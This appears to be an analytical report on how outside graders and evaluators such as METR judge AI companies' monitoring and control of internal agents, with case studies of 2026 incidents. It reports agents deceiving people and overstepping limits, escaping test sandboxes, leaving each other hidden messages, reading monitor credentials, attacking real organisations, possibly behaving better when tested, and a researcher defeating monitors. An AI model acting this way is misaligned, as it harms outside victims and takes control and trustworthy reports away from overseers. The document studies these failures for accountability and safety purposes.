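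One of the 37 indicators, "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions", covers whether companies use technical controls to detect and prevent misalignment during internal use. It is in the Existential Safety domain, along with indicators for a company's overall strategy on extreme risks, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The experts grade whole domains, so they don't grade control separately.

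A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had little evidence on control. Its July 2025 grading sheet, *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), recorded each company's stated control plans separately from the safeguards it had implemented. The institute found neither for Meta. It found no public control plan for OpenAI either, only a commitment in the company's safety framework to require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment if a model reached the "High" level of cyber capability. The framework listed four possible oversight measures, including an AI monitor that supervises agents, but did not specify which OpenAI would use.

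By June 2026 the graders had more to read. OpenAI had described its monitoring of internal coding agents, and Anthropic had published catch rates. The institute also noted monitoring commitments from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and loss-of-control provisions from Meta. The grades were still very low:

| Company | Existential Safety | Overall grade | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
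| Anthropic | D+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

Meta went from no public control plan to some written provisions and still failed the domain. The published grade doesn't show whether the graders had a low opinion of the provisions or whether Meta's weak record on the other three indicators outweighed them.

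Control also has little influence on the overall grade. If graders weighted the domain's four indicators equally, control would account for 1/4 × 1/6, or about 4 percent, of the total. Moving from the worst possible control rating to the best would raise a company's overall grade by about 0.18 points, less than the gap between a C and a C+. Graders can choose their own weights, so the true figure may be higher, but the overall grade is still not a good measure of how well a company controls its agents.

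The reviewers' comments are more informative than the grades. They questioned the reliance on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The institute therefore advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. Guidelight reached a similar view a month later using a different rubric. But both groups were reading publications from largely the same companies, so their agreement is better evidence of what those publications lack than of what the companies do.

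Comments in other domains address who could stop a system, which a containment plan would have to specify. The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's framework doesn't say who has the authority to decide. These findings are about releasing a model, and a company could have separate arrangements for shutting down an internal agent. But if a company hasn't said who can stop a planned release, it probably hasn't told outsiders who can stop an agent at short notice.

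Between the winter 2025 edition and 2026, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Meta rose from D to D+. The trend is hard to interpret because the institute also added one expert grader and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, which may account for some of the changes.

OpenAI's lower grade also depends on a margin of 0.02 points, since it scored 2.28 and the institute's C+ starts at 2.3. The summer text gives the company a C+ in one place, but the table gives it a C. The C matches the score, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C. The text and table also disagree on the top grade for Existential Safety, which is C- in the text and D+ in the table.

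### How the rubric sets the score

Other groups have scored company policies on percentage scales, with very different results.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 policies from *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* and found that none met more than 82 percent of best practice. Other researchers scored the 16 companies that signed voluntary AI commitments at the White House in 2023, using 30 indicators and evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) was stricter. It assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores in its first version ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

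| Scoring | Standard | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | What the companies had promised in 2023 | 83% |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 42 policies for frontier AI safety | 82% |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | 37 indicators, weighted by experts | 2.66 out of 4.3 |
| Guidelight | Six control practices | 2.50 out of 5 |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 65 criteria, many from high-risk industries | 35% |

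The scores of 83 percent and 35 percent in this table measure different things, so they don't show a decline. The White House study scored companies against promises they had made. The study of frameworks scored their policies against the standards of an industry where accidents kill people, so a company could do well on the first and badly on the second without changing anything.

The White House study shows large differences between companies. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100 percent, and on five, at least one scored 0. At least three commitments must fall in both groups, so full marks were achievable on some promises for which other signatories had shown no public evidence of action.

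Early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum tended to score higher. They may have done more to keep their promises, or they may just have published more about what they did. The evidence also predates the long-running internal agents that most concern Guidelight, so OpenAI's score of 83 percent is almost no help in judging whether OpenAI could contain one of those agents in 2026.

### Whether the scorers agree

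If two careful readers give the same document different scores, the score depends partly on the reader. Guidelight sensibly guards against individual error by using two scorers and a third to reconcile their scores. But the reconciled score doesn't show how far apart the first two were. A 2 that both scorers gave from the start is more trustworthy than a 2 that the third scorer settled on after ratings of 1 and 4. A one-point change in the rating for one practice moves a company's average by 0.17, which would be enough to break the tie between Anthropic and OpenAI.

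The Future of Life Institute averages its experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agreed. Small disagreements could matter, because OpenAI was about 0.02 points short of a C+. If one expert had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in one domain, its overall score would have risen by roughly that much, even if all seven experts had graded that domain.

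The experts seem to have differed in some of their judgments. When they assessed governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. The first group gave no weight to the lack of information, but the second may have counted it slightly in the companies' favour. The institute's summary also says that panelists judged the leading companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". In the detailed findings for that domain, the phrase comes from one reviewer, who called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Others probably agreed, given the low grades, but the summary makes the criticism sound more widely shared than the detailed text does.

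A better approach is to publish the reasoning behind each score, so that outsiders can find a particular judgement and dispute it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a score, supporting quotations and an explanation for each of its 780 pairs of company and criterion. The White House researchers did something similar for 480 pairs, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published a spreadsheet in which readers can replace the scores with their own.

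Agreement between scoring projects is weaker evidence than it looks, because they borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a research nonprofit, and also drew on SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's own experts did the grading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* follows criteria developed by Campos, who leads SaferAI, and colleagues. If SaferAI's approach overlooks something, the other two may overlook it too.

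### Credit for writing and credit for doing

Scoring from documents can reward a company for writing down a promise before it has acted on it. SaferAI gave xAI 0 percent for risk management in October 2024 and 18 percent the following year. Over the same period Anthropic's score fell, in part because it had removed a commitment on insider threats shortly before releasing its Claude 4 models. SaferAI had also made its method more detailed, which explains some of the change. Both new scores may have been fair judgements of the companies' policies, but the scores could have changed without any change in how the companies controlled their models.

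In its summer 2026 Index, the institute praised Anthropic's framework for its commitments to third-party audits, but under risk assessment, one reviewer faulted the company for having "no independent audit". Both statements can be true, since a company can commit to audits it has not yet had. The institute separates what a company has promised from what it has done, which lets readers see the gap, but the overall grade averages the two.

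Removing the institute's Information Sharing domain and averaging the other five is one way to estimate how much the institute rewards openness in itself. Anthropic would keep its C+ and OpenAI its C, but Google DeepMind would fall from C to C-. This is only a partial test, because the experts relied heavily on published documents in the other domains too. Some Information Sharing indicators also have little to do with safeguards, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

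Guidelight's scoring seems less affected by this problem. Google had the most detailed plans for future controls, yet Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher. If Guidelight had mainly rewarded well-written statements of intent, Google would probably have done better.

Honesty can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company in the Index to disclose how its outside testing relates to internal use, and it acknowledged that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment earlier. The advice is good, but companies that said nothing about the timing did not receive it among their main recommendations. OpenAI still shared the top letter grade for risk assessment, so its candour did it little harm. Even so, a company whose lawyers already favour silence might wrongly conclude that it should disclose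 less.

When companies publish very little, graders have little basis for telling the companies apart. The institute gave DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai the same three main recommendations in the same words, starting with the advice to publish a full safety framework. But it also credited Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing the risks of internal deployment. These may be more useful for containment than a well-written policy with no procedure behind it, though Z.ai still received an F in Existential Safety.

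The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify company claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and struggles to tell poor transparency from poor implementation. A more detailed rubric would not solve these problems. If a company reports that it monitors all its coding agents but the monitor has been failing for months, every scorer could agree on a high mark and be wrong. Finding the error takes inside access like that of METR's staff in its pilot.

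### How the companies responded

The Future of Life Institute gave the companies a chance to fill in the gaps by sending them a survey in April 2026. Three of its 35 questions were about internal deployment and 16 were about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI did not. The Index therefore draws on slightly more than public documents, but the survey answers are still the companies' own statements.

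After the winter edition in December 2025, Euronews (2025) asked the companies for comment and initially heard back only from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the same article, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that when the companies were asked about their plans to control AGI (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), "none had a plan". This goes further than the institute's evidence allows, because in its July grading sheet the institute wrote "No public control plan found", which leaves open the possibility of a confidential one.

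In 2025, Google DeepMind complained that recent outside reports had not taken all of its safety work into account and that its approach "extends well beyond what's captured". This is very likely true of any large company, as the graders admit. But Google DeepMind named no additional safeguard in its reply, so the graders had nothing new to score. It could have answered the criticism on control by identifying one measure that the graders had missed and publishing how much internal activity that measure covers.

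## What evaluators found when given inside access

Google DeepMind's complaint that outsiders see only part of its safety work applies less to evaluators the company gives inside access. They can ask follow-up questions, attack the safeguards directly, and compare the private version of a document with the public one. METR has published more of this work than any other group covered here, so limits on its access and independence affect much of the evidence.

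### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, about the risk that AI agents working inside a company would intentionally cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, including how they used those models internally. METR could also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

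METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in its public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a page that collects METR's own posts. The companies therefore had some control over the evidence readers saw.

METR mainly assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. It also found that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

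METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own information about their agents. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills an agent would need to stay hidden from people looking for it.

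The evidence on motive came from incidents, some of which the companies had reported to METR privately. METR rated each one on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it tried to conceal this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. "Motive" here therefore doesn't require a desire for such power, since an agent could start unauthorised copies of itself just to finish a task.

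On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It thought monitoring the models' reasoning would probably work, because the best models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The companies supported this view with information about their models' architecture and said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

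That last statement is weaker evidence than the architecture. A company can influence a model's reasoning without intending to, and according to Zvi, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that the chain of thought had been considerably exposed to grading pressure. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that graders score highly.

The reassuring part of METR's conclusion also assumes that people are already looking for a problem. Someone has to suspect one before an active investigation can begin, and someone with the authority has to order a high-priority shutdown. METR had evidence that such an effort would succeed against the agents of early 2026, but the companies have published very little about who would start one or how quickly.

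### Attacking the monitors

The Frontier Risk Report drew on the three-week test in which a METR researcher, working inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. Anthropic gave the researcher substantial access to internal systems and made staff available to answer questions. The test covered only some of the company's monitoring and security systems. METR, an outside evaluator, judged that none of the newly found weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

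OpenAI later allowed a similar test. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal misalignment monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR announced the result on October 22, two months after Guidelight's cut-off, so OpenAI's score for control could not reflect it.

These tests confirm that both companies have working monitors, and that a skilled person can sometimes defeat them. They don't measure what share of ordinary misbehaviour the monitors flag, which would take a seeded test. Finding several weaknesses in three weeks suggests that the companies' own staff had not searched hard enough, or were too close to the systems to search well.

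### Where METR agreed with Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's earliest such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

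METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and gave a separate verdict on each of 15 claims:

| METR's verdict | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 9 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible |
| Mostly agree | 5 | Models trained with Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own |
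| Uncertain | 1 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's assessment |
| Disagree | 0 | |

METR criticized the arguments more than the conclusions. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15 claims, including the main one.

One of METR's two major objections was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better. METR also knew of misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. For these reasons, it could not tell whether the model was able to hide its goals. The question still matters because Anthropic's August argument depends on a similar claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

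METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do autonomously. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

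METR accepted the overall conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, a fact outside Anthropic's argument. METR would have been less confident without that record. A model that stays inside the company, such as Model 2, has no public record, so the conclusion has to depend more on the written argument, which was the part METR found weakest.

METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. By August, the fuller of Anthropic's two monitors examined 25 percent of impactful actions by common coding agents. If the 10 and 25 percent figures measure the same thing, which isn't certain, the chance that a perfect monitor would flag at least one of ten independent attempts would have risen from 65 to 94 percent.

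Anthropic also revised its report in response to METR's review. METR sent its draft review on February 25, and after Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends the earlier review, which assesses the report as METR first received it. Someone who read only the revised report would not know how many problems METR had found.

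In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report in the same way, publishing an original and an updated review. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated.

### What the public documents had left out

Some of the most useful facts in METR's reviews came from private correspondence. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for features that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the environments, and that staff had given those a basic check by hand.

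Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. That made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors. The public report gave readers no reason to make either adjustment.

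Inside access can also show that a company's public wording is accurate but not very informative. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

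This example is about research speed, but a developer could similarly say that monitoring covers "most" internal usage while keeping the precise figure private.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Otherwise, a company could hire a friendly evaluator, and the public would have trouble telling that evaluator's verdict from a rigorous one.

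METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic fell well short of that ideal, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside scientists could not check the judgements they would be most likely to dispute.

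### Government testing

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) charts how often models succeed at autonomy tasks, including simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. These results help show how much damage an uncontrolled agent could do, but they do not measure whether a company's safeguards would stop it.

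AISI also published an incident report on August 4 about the test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets online. Anthropic explained that the tester had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI, a government body, thus gave the public important evidence about the model ten days before Anthropic published its next full account of risk, the August risk report.

Other AISI findings have reached the public only through a company. Anthropic mentioned that its earlier models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in AISI's tests, and that Opus 4.6 had improved. METR objected that Anthropic had not explained the improvement, but withdrew the objection after receiving a private explanation, which it did not publish.

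In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests frontier models. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described work with CAISI and AISI on safeguards against misuse and on protecting a customer product from takeover by attackers. That work dealt with hostile outsiders, and the companies chose what to disclose. None of these government results measures how well a company monitors its internal agents or how quickly it could shut them down, though either agency may have tested this confidentially.

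### Who pays and who decides

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Its funders include AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, so it probably does not need any company's money to survive.

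METR needs access to the companies' models. The companies give it a significant amount of free usage, and Anthropic now also provides equipment and office space. The criteria for evaluators in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial criterion, but its operational independence is harder to judge because an evaluator of internal systems can do very little if the company withdraws access.

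Gyges also points to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. The concern is reasonable, but METR wrote in November that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is some evidence that these ties have not made its approval automatic.

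Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership, so six people inside Anthropic could be more than a fifth of that staff, leaving few for the other companies.

The terms of access have varied from one project to the next:

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact it or veto publication |
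| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and some non-public information at four companies | Approve the use of non-public evidence |
| Review of Anthropic's August misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Redact it or veto publication |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information |
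| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | Redact information in categories fixed in advance |

Better access for evaluators did not always mean the public saw more of the evidence. In March, Anthropic made five redactions in its own report. METR thought the redactions were reasonable overall and had little influence on its conclusions, although it would have published part of one passage. The October review had no redactions, but its reviewers had seen little beyond one document. In November, METR saw far more, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

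Under the newest terms, Anthropic also keeps the final say over redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the agreed categories of sensitive material. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings.

Companies have legitimate reasons to be careful, since an evaluator can leak secrets or be hacked. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier this year and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and they discuss it under a codename. This protects the company but leaves fewer colleagues able to catch a mistake in the analysis.

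The company can also limit the scope of a review by controlling how long an evaluator stays and which data it sees. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI over the summer, the original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because the data they had seen was too limited. OpenAI was right to do so, but METR depended on the company's willingness to extend the visit.

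A company can refuse such a review or offer less than it promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this, but concludes that the agreements fall short of the pledge.

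Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is fairly accurate about access but not about authority, because examiners get their powers from the state and a bank cannot dismiss them over what they find. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Legal backing would protect METR's independence better than another promise from Anthropic, because the company could not withdraw it.

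### The second round

METR argued in its progress report that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising for finding misalignment risks than assessing one model at its release. An internal agent may do months of work before any release, and its access can change during that time. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, run from August to October 2026, after the February and March work behind the Frontier Risk Report.

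In the assessments proposed on the same page, METR would evaluate control by analysing whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. It would also examine the developer's internal incidents, whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

METR's published results from the autumn cover OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's research separately. No second report on all four companies had turned up by early December. Such a report would be valuable partly because the same team would have examined every company. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluation results hard to compare.

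METR's finding that companies could shut down a rogue deployment is also becoming dated. It applied to the agents of February and March, and METR expected the margin of safety to shrink within months.

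## What the 2026 incidents showed about the disclosures

A company can shut down misbehaving agents only if someone decides to. On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI alerted staff to agents probing the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the agents were leaving each other messages on a shared internal system. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

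Between July 21 and August 5, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations during hacking tests. These cases let readers compare what the companies had said about monitoring and containment with what happened.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report that OpenAI published with it. The victim's account comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

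| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected system offline; hacking tests resume on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
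| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, having detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation; staff begin stopping test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its first public statement |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full account |

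OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened, but the alert that led staff to start stopping the test runs came 22 days after the June alert. In between, OpenAI dealt with the July 5 outage and let hacking tests resume. Hugging Face noticed sooner, although it did not know that a test was under way. Its later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, records about 17,600 actions by the attacker between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face told the public three days after the last action, before it knew which model was responsible.

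Shutting the model down also took a while. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work involving that family of models by July 23, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29, ten days after staff began stopping tests. On July 28, the company had told the public that it had deactivated the model. This may have been accurate for the version involved, but readers would not have guessed that another version was still running.

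In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but the statement left out the June alert and the late May observations, which the public learned about 36 days later. OpenAI corrected some other points within a week. It had first called the main model "pre-release", but on July 28 it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

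Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points that OpenAI had by then added to its earlier post. For the next four weeks, the best public account of OpenAI's failure came from Hugging Face, the victim.

The August report also gave some support to Guidelight's worry that a misbehaving AI could disable a company's controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Reading those credentials is worryingly close to switching off the sensors, though not the same.

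### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's accounts give this sequence:

- **January:** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems. Anthropic does not notice.
- **April:** The earliest of three further incidents takes place.
- **July 23:** Anthropic begins its search and stops all its hacking tests the same day.
- **July 24:** It identifies three incidents.
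- **July 27:** It notifies Irregular, the security company that built the tests, and contacts the three affected organisations. It reaches two.
- **July 30:** It publishes its first account.
- **August:** It finds the January incident.
- **Between August 31 and September 10:** It discloses the January incident and withdraws part of its July explanation.

Anthropic gave only the month of the January and April incidents, so the delays in discovering them are given as ranges. It took between 85 and 114 days to discover the April incident and at least 182 days to discover the January one. Neither of the organisations Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The public registry's routine defences removed it automatically after about an hour, before Anthropic responded, but 15 real systems had already run it.

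Nobody contained these attacks while they were happening. The test runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to step in if anyone had been watching.

On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, and in its written reasoning Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic then re-ran the models from various points in the transcripts with different evidence. In the later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed. It now thought the models had been reckless and their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated.

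The most reassuring detail in the July account was that one model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. This also looked weaker after Anthropic re-ran the case, because the model carried on attacking in most of the alternative versions.

Anthropic also checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. Its live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but its new offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worried Anthropic most. On August 31, the company announced that it had expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. Even if that expansion had covered the Mythos 5 test, offline monitoring of that kind would probably not have flagged the incident.

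### Meta's case

Meta has published so little that almost no timeline is possible. On August 5, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and, according to one source, changed that company's internal systems. Later that day, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to CTV News. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating.

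Irregular had told Meta about the incident, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta did not name the victim, identify the systems involved or say whether the model had taken any data. It also did not give the date of the attack, so outsiders can't tell how long Meta had known before the press found out.

In a letter of August 7, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta for nearly everything missing from its account. The office requested a time-stamped timeline from the model's first unauthorised action to the final repair, the date Meta notified the victim, and an explanation of why automated systems had not stopped the attack. It also asked who at Meta can approve a test with reduced safeguards, and set a deadline of September 7. These are good questions for any developer, and a company with decent logs could answer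 most of them without exposing a weakness.

The table below compares the delays. "Discovery" means the day on which a company connected its own models to an attack.

| Interval | OpenAI | Anthropic, first three cases | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to discovery | 12 days from July 8, or 55 from May 26 | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | Not disclosed |
| Discovery to notifying the victim | Same day for Hugging Face | 3 days for the two it reached | Not disclosed |
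| Discovery to first public statement | 1 day | 6 days | Not disclosed |
| First statement to fuller account | 36 days | 32 to 42 days | None found |

Anthropic and OpenAI both took much less time to disclose incidents than to discover them. Their conduct in July would have largely met a disclosure rule that counts time from discovery, even though one of Anthropic's cases had gone unnoticed since January.

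### Whether the cases differ in kind

Irregular, which built the environments in both Anthropic's and Meta's cases, argues that those incidents should not be grouped with OpenAI's. A mistake had left internet access open and the models used it, which in Irregular's view involved neither a sandbox escape nor sophisticated hacking. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out.

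The distinction is real, and Anthropic made it too. Different safeguards failed at the two companies. Checking the configuration before each test might have prevented Anthropic's incidents but would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's agents also coordinated across separate tests, whereas each of Anthropic's incidents involved one copy of Claude working alone.

But Irregular has an obvious interest in describing its mistake as minor, and the argument covers only how the models got out, not what they did next. Anthropic's later assessment found that the models' own behaviour was part of the problem, and in one case Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Detection also appears to have followed the same pattern as at OpenAI in early July. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Nolan that conventional monitoring had missed some of the activity as it happened.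 Deeper analysis of the records found it later.

### What the earlier claims had covered

The incidents did not contradict most of the companies' earlier claims, because those claims did not cover the tests in which the incidents took place. OpenAI's March account described its internal coding agents. In August the company said that before the incident it had been monitoring a large majority of those agents' use and "many" of its frontier training runs, but not the evaluations involved, so the March figures could all be correct.

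"Many" is harder to assess. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen as training went on. A reader cannot tell from "many" whether OpenAI was monitoring that run. If it was, the monitoring failed or staff ignored it; otherwise the claim was true but did not cover this run.

On July 20, the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, it also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post described how the company had paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures its tests had missed, and had added monitoring before restoring limited access. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left those safeguards off during the hacking test. The July 20 post gave readers no reason to expect this.

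A week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, Zvi sensibly concluded from that post that if a model keeps finding surprising ways out of its sandbox, its developer should expect smarter models to find more, even after closing the known ones.

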